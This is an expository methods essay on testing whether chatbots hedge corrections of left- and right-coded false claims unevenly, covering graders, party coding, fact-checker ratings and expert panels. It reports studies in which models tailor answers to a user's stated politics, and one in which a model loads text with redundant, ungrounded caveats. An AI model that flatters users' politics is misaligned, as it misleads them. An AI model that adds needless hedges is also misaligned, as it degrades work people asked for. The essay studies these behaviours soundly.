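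In paragraphs analysing results, the human authors' originals had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's versions, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's. Two PhD students checked Astra's revisions against the full papers and judged most of the added qualifications they examined redundant. Astra also retracted some of the original claims, but those retractions mostly corrected real overstatements. AI reviewers gave higher scores to qualified versions that human readers found harder to read, so relying on a model to judge whether a caveat is useful is risky.

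The same distinction applies to political corrections. "This estimate covers only one year" may reflect a real weakness in the evidence, while "future research could change this" applies to almost any claim. Both caveats raise H, but only the one grounded in the evidence is also reflected in E, the reference confidence.

Mentioning an opposing view doesn't necessarily weaken a correction either. "Some people still believe this" reports what those people believe, while "the evidence is mixed" qualifies the verdict. The grading prompt in *Jagged Judges* counts opposing arguments, uncertainty and caveats as hedging, and Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives similarly combines them. Linguists' categories help somewhat. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts hedges into those about what is true, those that report what others believe, and conditional ones.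 But a report of belief can also express the verdict, as "most economists doubt this" does, so a grader has to judge each phrase by its role in the correction.

Refusals need their own category. In the human ratings collected by Tao, Yeh and colleagues, a refusal to answer scores zero confidence, so its H would be 1. The grading prompt of Yeh and colleagues instead assigns high confidence when a chatbot firmly says there is not enough information. Under that rule, "There is not enough evidence to say" could get an H close to 0, although it corrects nothing. Madras and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling refusals separately.

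A safer procedure is to record refusals first, then the verdict, and then the strength of the verdict. Language models can be good at recording the verdict. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a grader sorted answers by whether they endorsed a known false claim, rejected it or did neither, and agreed with the majority of three people on 98 of 100 answers. The other two answers repeated the false claim in a hedged form such as "some studies suggest", which the grader labeled endorsement and the people labeled unclear. Both disagreements therefore involved the kind of wording that a grader has to judge when scoring hedging.

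### Coding claims by party

A coder can assign a claim to the party whose politicians make it, the party that benefits if people believe it, or the party whose voters believe it. The definitions of left-coded and right-coded claims use more than one of these rules, which can conflict.

The claim that childhood vaccines cause autism can be coded differently depending on the rule. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. repeated it in 2023 while seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, so a coder who went by speaker, and treated him as the speaker, would have coded it as left-leaning. A coder who went by belief would code it as right-leaning if a survey found more believers among Republicans. Under the beneficiary rule it might have no code, since neither party clearly gains from it. The code under the speaker rule would also have changed when Kennedy later joined a Republican administration.

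Coding by belief is the easiest rule to check against data. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, apply a version of it to survey answers. They code an answer as Democratic if its support among Democrats exceeds its support among Republicans by the largest margin in Pew Research Center surveys. Those surveys date from 2017 to 2021 and mostly cover opinions. A test of corrections would need current polling on whether people believe each false claim, which may not exist for new rumours.

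Researchers can also code the text of a claim. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) gives language models a rubric for US news articles that covers economic policy, social values, government authority, group equality, and support for or criticism of politicians. The rubric suits opinionated articles better than a bare factual claim about vaccines, which may contain none of these cues.

Testers should code each claim by party before they see any replies, and calculate the gap under at least two coding rules. If the gap changes sign between rules, the result depends on the coding. Testers should leave out claims that both sides believe at similar rates rather than assign them to a party.

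### How scoring creates a false gap

A grader's political lean can distort its scores. A grader that finds a left-coded claim plausible may rate a cautious correction of it as appropriately firm, but rate a cautious correction of a right-coded claim as evasive. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three graders, chosen to span the political range of the models in its early tests, on three control texts. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, a clearly left-wing text averaged 50.1, a clearly right-wing text −62.3, and a text meant to be balanced 15.5. The balanced text may have leaned slightly left, or the graders may have shared a lean. The graders agreed closely, but this does not show which explanation is correct, because graders with the same lean would also agree.

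The wording of a question can also affect the score. OpenAI found more bias in replies to charged questions than to neutral ones, so if a test phrases one side's claims more angrily, the anger may account for the gap it measures. Even a neutral-sounding request can change how much a model hedges. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, models asked only to polish a paragraph added no more ungrounded qualifications than its authors had, while models asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns added the most. If testers ask a chatbot to "fact-check" right-coded claims but to "explain" left-coded ones, the difference in task could produce a gap by itself. The experiments used academic writing, so the size of any such effect on political corrections is unknown.

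### Chatbots that infer who is asking

A chatbot may also adapt its answers to the politics it infers in the questioner. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected 30,990 responses using two political quizzes and 1,540 Pew survey questions. For each survey question, they measured whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

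They then repeated the 500 most partisan survey questions, unchanged except for one sentence added in front, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Stated identity of the questioner | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

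On the paper's distance measure, answers shifted on average about eight times as far to the right for a conservative as they did to the left for a progressive. An academic who gave no political identity got almost the same answers as a questioner who gave no identity at all.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models assume a left-leaning questioner by default. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked each model which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner gave no identity, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. When asked to describe the default questioner, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

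The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study had little room to move further left, which explains part of the eightfold difference. They may also have read "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it cannot explain why the models expected Democratic answers when the prompt stated no identity. A model's account of what a questioner wants also does not prove what drove its answer. Because the questions asked for opinions in multiple-choice form, the results do not show that chatbots soften factual corrections to the same degree.

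If chatbots do soften corrections to suit a user's stated politics, the effect on a partisan test could be large. For example, a chatbot might normally hedge by 0.10 on every claim, but by 0.25 when a conservative asks about a right-coded claim. When users state no identity, its raw gap is zero. If the tester copies right-coded claims from openly conservative users and left-coded claims from openly progressive ones, the gap becomes +0.15. The chatbot does treat these users differently, but the tester would wrongly attribute the difference to the claims. Testers can avoid this error by putting every claim to the chatbot under each identity, including none, and reporting a separate gap for each.

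### Checking the scores

As a safeguard, a tester could hide party cues from the grader by replacing the names of parties and politicians in corrections with neutral labels. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, masked country names and found that its grader's scores changed only slightly. Masking cannot hide everything, since a reply about gun control reveals its subject without naming a party. A stricter check is to grade the same reply twice with the party labels swapped, because any change in H must then come from the grader.

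*Poli-Bias* also rescored every pair of replies with a model from a different company, and its main grader came from a company whose models were not in the test. Using several graders reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but not of a lean they share, so people must also check the scores, and they should come from both parties. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers from the researchers' lab rated the political stance of 100 replies, and their average ratings correlated at 0.626 with those of a panel of models. The test was demanding because the replies came from the condition on which the models agreed least, but a single correlation cannot show whether the panel erred more on one side.

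To find that out, testers need to compare human and machine scores separately for left-coded and right-coded claims. Let b be the average amount by which the grader's H exceeds the human score on each side. Then

measured gap = gap in human scores + (b for right-coded claims − b for left-coded claims).

If a grader scores replies to left-coded claims 0.02 too high and replies to right-coded claims 0.08 too high, it adds 0.06 to the gap. That is more than the 0.05 tilt in chatbot B's replies, yet the grader's scores could still correlate closely with human ratings overall. The sample of human-rated replies therefore has to be large enough on each side to detect an error as small as the gap the tester hopes to measure.

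## Fact-checker ratings as the reference

Once each claim has a hedging score and a party code, the tester needs a value of E for it. Fact-checkers are an obvious source because they have already researched and graded thousands of political claims. But their grades describe how accurate a statement is, and a fact-checker can be completely certain that a statement is only partly accurate.

### What a rating measures

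PolitiFact, the largest American fact-checking organisation, rates statements on a six-grade scale called the Truth-O-Meter. *Principles of PolitiFact*, by the organisation's founder, Bill Adair (2013), defines the grades roughly as follows.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant left out |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarifying or adding to |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context |
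| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

Half True and Mostly False depend on missing context as well as accuracy, and Pants on Fire adds a judgement of severity. None of the definitions covers how sure the fact-checker is.

A Half True rating therefore doesn't mean 50% confidence that a claim is true. Suppose a governor says that unemployment in her state fell by two points during her term. The figure is right, but unemployment fell just as fast in the neighbouring states. A fact-checker might rate the claim Half True for leaving that out, while having no doubt about any of the numbers. If a tester entered the rating as E = 0.5, a chatbot would have to sound undecided to match it. A better reply would state flatly that the figure is correct and that neighbouring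 states saw the same fall.

Fact-checkers can also give a severe rating to a claim whose truth is uncertain. In 2012 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said someone had told him that Mitt Romney paid no taxes for ten years. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire, although, as the journalism site Nieman Lab pointed out, nobody could know whether it was true until someone produced evidence. The rating makes sense under PolitiFact's rules, which put the burden of proof on the speaker. But it shows only that Reid failed to support his claim, which doesn't establish that Romney had paid his taxes.

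Compound claims are another problem because PolitiFact gives each one a single overall grade. The economist David Friedman describes a check by its sister project, PunditFact, of the claim that real wages had stayed flat for 40 years because of Federal Reserve policy. PunditFact found the part about wages largely correct, but the economists it consulted did not blame the Fed, and it rated the whole claim Mostly False. A chatbot might confirm the first part and correct the second. Judging its hedging on the correction would then require an E for the second part alone.

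In the Duke Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), Adair accepts that reducing a complex check to a rating of Half True is subjective, but adds that thorough research and a detailed methodology support each rating.

### Getting a confidence figure

The quickest method is to space the six grades evenly, from E = 0 for True to E = 1 for Pants on Fire. This assumes that every step between grades is the same size and that a harsher grade means greater certainty. The second assumption clearly fails at the bottom of the scale. False and Pants on Fire claims are both inaccurate, but even spacing gives them 0.8 and 1. Under the rule H = 1 − E, a chatbot that flatly corrected both would appear 0.20 too firm on the False claim.

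Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, merged the two grades when they compared PolitiFact with Snopes, another American fact-checker. Spacing the remaining grades evenly would then put False at 1, which is more sensible, but would also put Half True at exactly 0.5.

Another option is to set E to the share of fact-checking organisations that judge a claim false. This is closer to a measure of confidence, because the organisations should disagree more often when the evidence is thin. It assumes that they reach their verdicts independently, although they read and cite one another's work. It also needs several verdicts on the same claim, which are scarce. With only two organisations, E can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The number of active fact-checkers has also fallen, from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*), and the *Washington Post*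 has abandoned its influential Fact Checker.

A tester with more money could survey fact-checkers directly. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged. They rated each article on several aspects of accuracy and labelled it true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of articles, and each chose a different label for 8.7%. Their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.69 on average for non-political articles but only 0.56 for political ones.

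Averaging the three ratings removes some of this noise. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, an average of three raters who correlate at 0.56 has a reliability of

(3 × 0.56) / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 0.79,

which means that about a fifth of the variation in the averages comes from the raters and not the articles. For non-political articles the reliability is about 0.87.

Even these fact-checkers rated accuracy, not their own confidence. A survey for this purpose would need them to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely a claim is to be false, which assumes that they can judge their own certainty well. A small exercise in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) suggests that such estimates are worth collecting. The four researchers independently checked ten statements by Donald Trump and could answer true, false or uncertain. They were unanimous on eight.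 On each of the other two, one researcher believed the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so, a doubt that a single published verdict of "false" would have hidden.

### Biased selection and biased rating

Critics accuse fact-checkers of two kinds of bias. Bias in selection is checking one party's dubious claims more often than the other's. Bias in rating is grading one party's claims more harshly than equally inaccurate claims from the other. The two biases affect a test that conditions on evidence in very different ways.

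Rating bias distorts the test directly, because the harsh grades become values of E. If fact-checkers set E 0.05 too high on every right-coded claim in the earlier six-claim example, chatbot A, which follows the evidence exactly, would appear to hedge 0.05 too much on those claims, as if it favoured the right. Chatbot B, which hedges 0.05 too little on them, would match the fact-checkers exactly and appear neutral. Adding more claims would not help, because every new right-coded claim would have the same error.

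Even with selection bias, E can be correct for every claim. If fact-checkers examined ten right-coded claims for each left-coded one but graded them all fairly, chatbot A's hedging would still equal 1 − E for every claim, and its adjusted gap would stay at zero.

Selection can still cause problems indirectly. If it is lopsided enough, few claims from the two sides will have similar values of E, leaving the tester little to compare. A chatbot may also have learned from published fact-checks and so sound surer about claims from the side they cover more. A good metric should detect this, because it would be a real tilt in the chatbot.

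### The critics' counts

Critics usually make their case by counting PolitiFact's ratings by party. The figures below come from *PARTISAN TILT* (2025) by NewsBusters, a conservative media-monitoring site, and cover checks of politicians and officials from January to October 2025.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 130 | 45 |
| Mostly False or worse | 110 (85%) | 13 (29%) |
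| Pants on Fire | 16 | 0 |

Trump accounted for 54 of the checks, and 50 of those received one of the bottom three grades. The Daily Signal, another conservative outlet, gives almost the same totals for the first five months of the year. It also quotes PolitiFact's explanation that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading or attention-getting statements.

The explanation about power fits 2025, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, but it fits Barack Obama's first term less well. *Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) reports that PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats from January 2009 to January 2013. The paper counts Half True and every lower rating as false, which makes 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones false.

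None of these counts can separate the possible causes. Republicans may have made more false claims, PolitiFact may have chosen weaker Republican claims to check, or it may have graded them more harshly. To show harsher grading, a critic would have to compare equally inaccurate claims.

Friedman attempts something like this case by case. PunditFact gave a Mostly True rating to the claim that the people who wanted Obama impeached were all white, older and on the far right of the Republican Party. Friedman points out that in the poll PunditFact cited, about a third of the public wanted impeachment, including about 17% of non-white people. His objection is strong, but he chose his examples to illustrate bias, so they cannot show how common it is.

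The mapping from grades to numbers can affect the measured skew. Of the claims in the bottom three grades, 16 of the 110 Republican ones were rated Pants on Fire, and none of the 13 Democratic ones were. If a tester scores Pants on Fire as 1 and False as 0.8, the extra 0.2 for ridiculousness raises the average E of those Republican claims by 0.2 × 16/110, or about 0.03, and leaves the Democratic average unchanged. A chatbot that responded only to accuracy would then appear to correct the Republican claims slightly too little.

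### Who gets checked, and why

Counts of published ratings leave out politicians whom PolitiFact never checked. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) included them in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*. They recorded how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress in each year from 2018 to 2021, for a total of 2,170 observations. They used regression to compare Republicans and Democrats with similar leadership positions, news coverage, time in office, social media activity and quality of posts.

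Republicans received an estimated 0.033 more checks a year than comparable Democrats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.094 to 0.160, so the data are consistent with no difference. Fame mattered far more than party, with party leaders receiving about two extra checks a year. Most members received none, and a fifth of the members received 90% of the checks. Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined.

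This weakens the charge of biased selection but does not rule it out. The average member received only 0.379 checks a year, so the upper end of the interval would still be a difference of about 40%. The study also leaves out presidents, and Trump accounts for over two-fifths of the Republican checks in NewsBusters' count. Greene and colleagues did not examine whether the ratings were fair, so their result does not rule out the bias that distorts E most.

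Elsewhere, fact-checkers' choice of whom to check does seem to follow politics. In *Both Judge and Party?*, Louis-Sidois studied six French fact-checkers that belong to news outlets and found that they were less likely to check people and groups who shared their outlet's leanings.

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois used a theoretical model to ask which motives could produce PolitiFact's pattern of checks. In the model, two politicians compete for votes, and a politician with no true fact to support her case can invent one. A fact-checker then chooses one politician to check. If he catches her lying, she loses the election and also suffers shame.

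A neutral fact-checker in this model wants only to catch lies. If one politician lied more often, he would check her every time, and she would stop lying. The outcome is stable only when both politicians' claims are equally likely to be false, because he then has no reason to favour checking either. PolitiFact's figures of 69% and 56% do not fit that prediction.

Two kinds of bias can fit, and they favour opposite parties. A fact-checker with a strong bias towards Democrats gains from exposing false Republican claims and from confirming true Democratic ones. A fact-checker with a weak bias towards Republicans wants to catch lies from both parties, but places a higher value, v, on catching a Democrat. He will keep checking both parties only if

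v × (false share of Democratic claims) = false share of Republican claims.

Democratic lies have to be rarer to offset their greater value to the fact-checker. With PolitiFact's figures, v would be 0.69/0.56, or about 1.23. This preference could be innocent if most of his readers lean left and he wants to correct the falsehoods they are most likely to see. This explanation works only if the shame cost is low and Republicans more often lack a true fact to cite.

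The model's case against neutrality depends on the fact-checker being free to move all his attention to whichever party lies more. Greene and colleagues report that PolitiFact aims to balance its checks across the parties. A fact-checker who did that could find unequal shares of false claims without being biased. The model also excludes rating bias by assuming that the fact-checker controls whom he checks but not the result.

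### How often fact-checkers agree

If ratings depended heavily on who wrote them, fact-checking organisations would often contradict one another about the same claim. Researchers have found few outright contradictions but a good deal of disagreement over how accurate a claim is. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports the highest agreement, for claims in campaign advertisements. Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) reports more mixed results for statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election.

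| Source | Fact-checkers | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute | FactCheck.org, *Washington Post*, PolitiFact | 150 claims in advertisements, 2008 and 2012 | 95–100% |
| Lim | *Washington Post*, PolitiFact | 77 statements | 49 ratings the same, 22 close |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes, PolitiFact | 749 claims, 2016–2022 | 69.6% of ratings the same |
| Markowitz and colleagues | *Washington Post*, PolitiFact | 109 statements by Trump as president | Severity ratings correlated at 0.45 |

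The level of agreement in Lim's results depends heavily on the choice of statistic. PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks and the *Post* 325, but only 77 statements appeared in both sets, according to the encyclopedia article *Fact checking*. The ratings were identical for 64% of these statements, the same rate of agreement as among the fact-checkers in *@Grok Is This True?*, and identical or close for 92%. An early draft of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two organisations did well on obvious truths and falsehoods, but much worse on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range.

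Lee and colleagues examined why Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings to the 228 claims on which they disagreed. In 98 cases, Snopes had used a category that PolitiFact lacks, such as Satire or Miscaptioned. In 57, an algorithm had matched claims that differed in a key detail, such as whether five people or one had died in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

Another 59 disagreements came from a difference in focus. For example, both organisations found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had grown. If the ratings were evenly spaced, E would be 0.8 using Snopes's rating and 0.6 using PolitiFact's, although neither organisation had any doubt about the salaries.

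Lee and colleagues found only one true contradiction, over whether the word "anyone" in a column by the Republican politician Ben Carson referred to immigrants or to all Americans. For present purposes, that count somewhat understates the disagreement. It excludes 13 cases in which Snopes had rated a claim Unproven and PolitiFact had rated it False. Lee and colleagues treated these as differences in timing, but E should measure the distance between "unproven" and "false".

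Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact's grades with the *Post*'s Pinocchios, which run from one for shading the facts to four for "whoppers". The two organisations nearly always agreed on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the number of Pinocchios given to Half True statements looked almost random. For example, the *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York. The correlation of 0.45 probably understates agreement across the whole scale, because the sample contained only statements that both organisations considered at least partly false or misleading.

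Fact-checkers agree most about flagrant falsehoods, which a chatbot should correct without hedging whichever side they come from, and least about claims in the middle of the scale, where precise values of E matter most for a test of hedging. Even perfect agreement would not rule out rating bias, since the fact-checking organisations might share a political lean.

### Ratings that change

In September 2020 a guest on Tucker Carlson's Fox News programme argued that the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. PolitiFact called this a conspiracy theory that scientists had already debunked. On 17 May 2021 it withdrew the check. In a note that Friedman quotes, PolitiFact explained that its sources had included researchers who said that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that their view was now "more widely disputed". PolitiFact now called the claim "unsupported by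 evidence and in dispute".

The trouble arose partly because the check merged two claims, one that the virus was deliberately manipulated and the other that an unmodified virus escaped from a laboratory. Genetic evidence against the first claim does not rule out the second. A tester using this material would need a separate E for each claim.

The date of the rating also matters. Suppose the September 2020 check corresponds to E = 1 and the May 2021 note to E = 0.6. A chatbot that now hedges by 0.40 on this right-coded claim is exactly right by the new rating but 0.40 too soft by the old one. In a test with ten right-coded claims, using the old rating for this one claim would add 0.04 to the average excess hedging on the right, nearly as much as chatbot B's entire tilt. A chatbot that still corrected the claim flatly would match the old rating but be 0.40 too firm by the new one.

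A rating can become outdated even when the fact-checker made no mistake. PolitiFact judges a statement on the information available when the speaker made it, so a rating may remain fair to the speaker long after the evidence has changed. The evidence can change within days. On 9 April 2021, Snopes gave an Unproven rating to the claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim False, citing Snopes' check and noting that the claim had been unproven at the time.

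Withdrawn checks can also disappear from a tester's sample. PolitiFact removed the laboratory check from its database, though it kept an archived copy online, so anyone who downloaded the ratings afterwards would miss the claim. Such a sample would underrepresent cases where fact-checkers changed their minds and where hedging would have been wise.

Testers should therefore record a date for every value of E and check for revisions shortly before collecting the chatbot's replies. A chatbot that cannot search the web may have no information from after a certain date, so testers should score it against the ratings from that date as well as the current ones. If a gap appears only against the current ratings, outdated information may explain it.

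## Expert panels and politically balanced crowds as the reference

Fact-checkers do not include their confidence in the grades they publish, and many conservatives suspect them of leaning left. Experts on a panel can state their confidence, and a crowd drawn from both parties is harder to accuse of favouring one. But experts may lean left too, and a crowd may fail to approve a sound correction because half its members dislike it.

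### Turning economists' votes into a number

The Clark Center, whose economists judged the claim about corporate power and inflation, regularly polls more than 80 economists on its US and European panels. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the members as senior faculty at the most elite research universities. Each member responds to a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or gives no opinion, and rates their confidence from 1 to 10.

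The Clark Center publishes unweighted and confidence-weighted percentages for each statement. According to its *Methodology*, the unweighted percentages are shares of the whole panel, including members who did not answer. To calculate the weighted percentage for an answer, the centre adds up the confidence of the members who chose it and divides by the total confidence of everyone who responded.

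The two can differ a lot. In this invented example, ten economists vote on a false claim.

| Vote | Economists | Confidence of each | Total confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Disagree | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Uncertain | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agree | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| No answer | 1 | – | – |

Five of the ten reject the claim, so the unweighted share is 50%. The weighted share is (18 + 24)/54, or 78%. Under the rule H = 1 − E, a chatbot should hedge by 0.50 if the tester uses the unweighted share and by 0.22 if the tester uses the weighted one. Leaving out the economist who did not answer accounts for about 6 points of the difference, and the confidence weights account for the other 22.

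The weighted share seems the better choice because it gives more influence to economists who feel sure of their answers, but the weights are only relative, so it doesn't measure how sure the panel is overall. If all ten economists disagreed with a confidence of 2, the weighted share would be 100%, the same as if they had all disagreed with a confidence of 10, and E would be 1 even though nobody on the panel felt sure about the claim.

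A tester can avoid this by using the individual votes. One simple rule converts each vote into a probability that the claim is false, using 0.5 + c/20 for a vote to disagree with confidence c, 0.5 − c/20 for a vote to agree with confidence c, and 0.5 for "uncertain". The ten hesitant economists would then give E = 0.60, and the nine who answered in the table would give 0.72. The rule is arbitrary, but it distinguishes a hesitant panel from a sure one.

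It's also unclear exactly what the confidence score measures. The centre describes it as the panellist's confidence "in the topic", so an economist who knows the minimum wage research well might answer "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 because she is sure the research does not settle the question.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for confidence and probability. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees. On the probability scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The IPCC normally gives a probability only when its confidence is high.

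Confusing the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales would produce wrong values of E. The IPCC's 2021 report assigns low confidence to long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones of all strengths. If a user claims that climate change has already made hurricanes more frequent, a chatbot should therefore reply that the evidence is too weak to tell. A tester who took "low confidence" to mean "improbable" would set E near 1 and expect the chatbot to say the claim is false.

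### What the economists vote on

The panel has considered claims from both sides. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page lists the left-coded claim that President Biden's proposed 5% cap on rent increases would make middle-income Americans "substantially better off", and the right-coded claim that leaving the Paris climate agreement would bring a "measurable boost" to US growth. Researchers have tested chatbots against the panel's answers.

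Since September 2022 the centre has described the size of an effect only as "substantial" or "measurable". A "substantial" effect is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, while a "measurable" one has a clear direction but may be small. An economist who thinks that a rent cap would help middle-income tenants slightly should therefore vote against the centre's statement that it would help them substantially. Her vote is a reason to correct someone who promises large benefits, but not someone who says only that the cap would help. A tester who applied the panel's E to the weaker claim would expect the chatbot to correct it too firmly.

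Some statements are also worded as the opposite of the popular claim. One is that there is "little empirical evidence" that price gouging is causing high grocery prices, so economists who agree with it are rejecting the left-coded claim, and their votes count towards E. But they are voting on the evidence, and an economist could agree that there is little of it without being sure that price gouging never happened.

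### Whether experts' politics affects their answers

Economists' answers may reflect their political views. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this objection in *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, which uses the panel's earlier name. He was responding to another economist, Justin Wolfers, who had praised the panel as ideologically diverse and argued that its members agree remarkably often, even on questions that divide Washington. Anil Kashyap, one of the panel's organisers, told Caplan that there was no public data on members' politics. Caplan thought the list of names leaned heavily Democratic, and he cites research by Dan Klein that found three Democrats for every Republican among economists.

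Caplan doubts that studying economics turned economists into Democrats, because most economists he knows chose a party long before they chose a career. If it had, their Democratic lean would not matter, since their politics would follow from the evidence. His main example is the panel's verdict on the Obama administration's stimulus package, which 92% of the economists agreed had reduced unemployment. More than half thought its benefits exceeded its costs, a third were uncertain and fewer than one in six disagreed. Caplan argues that a panel of non-experts with two Democrats for every Republican would have given much the same answers.

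His comparison fits the vote on costs and benefits better than the vote on unemployment. If two-thirds of the panel were Democrats and all of them agreed about unemployment, they would account for 67 of the 92 percentage points. The other 25 points would have to come from the Republicans' 33, so about three-quarters of the Republicans must have agreed too. Politics alone can't explain a consensus that large, but it could explain the vote on costs and benefits, where a much smaller share agreed. A lopsided panel is therefore least reliable for contested claims, where a tester most needs a precise E.

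Caplan's own work offers evidence for the panel's defenders. He analyzed a survey that put the same questions to economists and the general public, and found that economists still agreed strongly after he controlled for party and ideology. The panel's answer on inflation also counts against a simple partisan explanation, because most members rejected a claim that is popular on the left, which a left lean would not predict.

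One panellist's comments, which the Clark Center publishes with his voting record, show that strong opinions need not follow party lines. When the centre asked whether making most green card applicants apply from overseas would reduce skilled immigration, he commented, "This is a stupid proposal." He also called a cap on petrol prices a "stupid idea", although price caps usually have more support on the left. But his comments are also a reminder that the economists bring policy opinions to questions of fact.

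Caplan proposes that the centre disclose its members' politics, consider reweighting their answers to match the public, and ask about policies that politicians are not yet fighting over. A hypothetical panel of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans shows what reweighting could do.

| Claim | Democrats who reject it | Republicans who reject it | Share of whole panel | Share with parties weighted equally |
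|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-coded | 18 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 67.5% | 75% |
| Right-coded | 27 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 82.5% | 75% |

A chatbot that hedged by 0.25 on both claims would match the reweighted panel. Against the full panel without reweighting, it would appear 0.075 too soft on the right-coded claim and 0.075 too firm on the left-coded one, a false tilt of 0.15 in favour of the right. However, the panel has only ten Republicans, so a single changed vote among them moves the reweighted share by 5 points. Reweighting also treats the two parties' experts as equally accurate, which may not be true of every claim.

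### Ideology and research findings

Ideology may also affect the research itself, so even a panel with no political leanings could be weighing slanted evidence. Borjas and Breznau (2026) tested this in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, using an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analysed the same data to see whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they began, the researchers stated whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed.

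The teams produced 1,253 estimates, where a positive number means that immigration increases support for social programmes. The averages barely differed, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. After Borjas and Breznau controlled for the researchers' disciplines, experience and skills, the difference grew from 0.033 to 0.085 and became statistically significant. They traced about two-thirds of this difference to five design choices. Other researchers, who reviewed the designs without knowing whose they were, gave lower scores to both the pro- and anti-immigration teams than to the moderate teams.

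The finding may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, report that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared when they used the original experiment's outcome measure and weights. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary on the dispute, also concludes that the study failed to document bias, but grants that such bias may exist.

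Two older experiments that Borjas and Breznau describe may be more relevant to expert panels, because panellists mostly judge other people's research. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Its two versions differed only in whether the activists turned out better or worse adjusted than other students, and left-leaning reviewers gave higher marks to the version that favoured the activists. In the other, Norwegian researchers evaluated a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups, and rated the same design more highly when its conclusion supported left-liberal views. Neither experiment involved economists, but Borjas and Breznau also cite an analysis of published economics articles that found a correlation between the articles' language and their authors' partisanship.

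This evidence is a reason to check expert judgements against those of people with other political leanings, but not to ignore experts. Even if ideology does affect individual studies, the effect may be too small to overturn a strong consensus.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes relies on ordinary X users instead of experts. They write notes correcting posts and rate one another's notes. *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) gives the example of a post claiming that a presidential candidate must win the popular vote. A user corrected it with a note explaining that the Electoral College decides the election, and that candidates had won without the popular vote in 2000 and 2016.

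X originally used majority rule to decide which notes to show. In March 2022 it switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). The algorithm infers raters' positions from how they rated earlier notes; X does not ask them which party they support.

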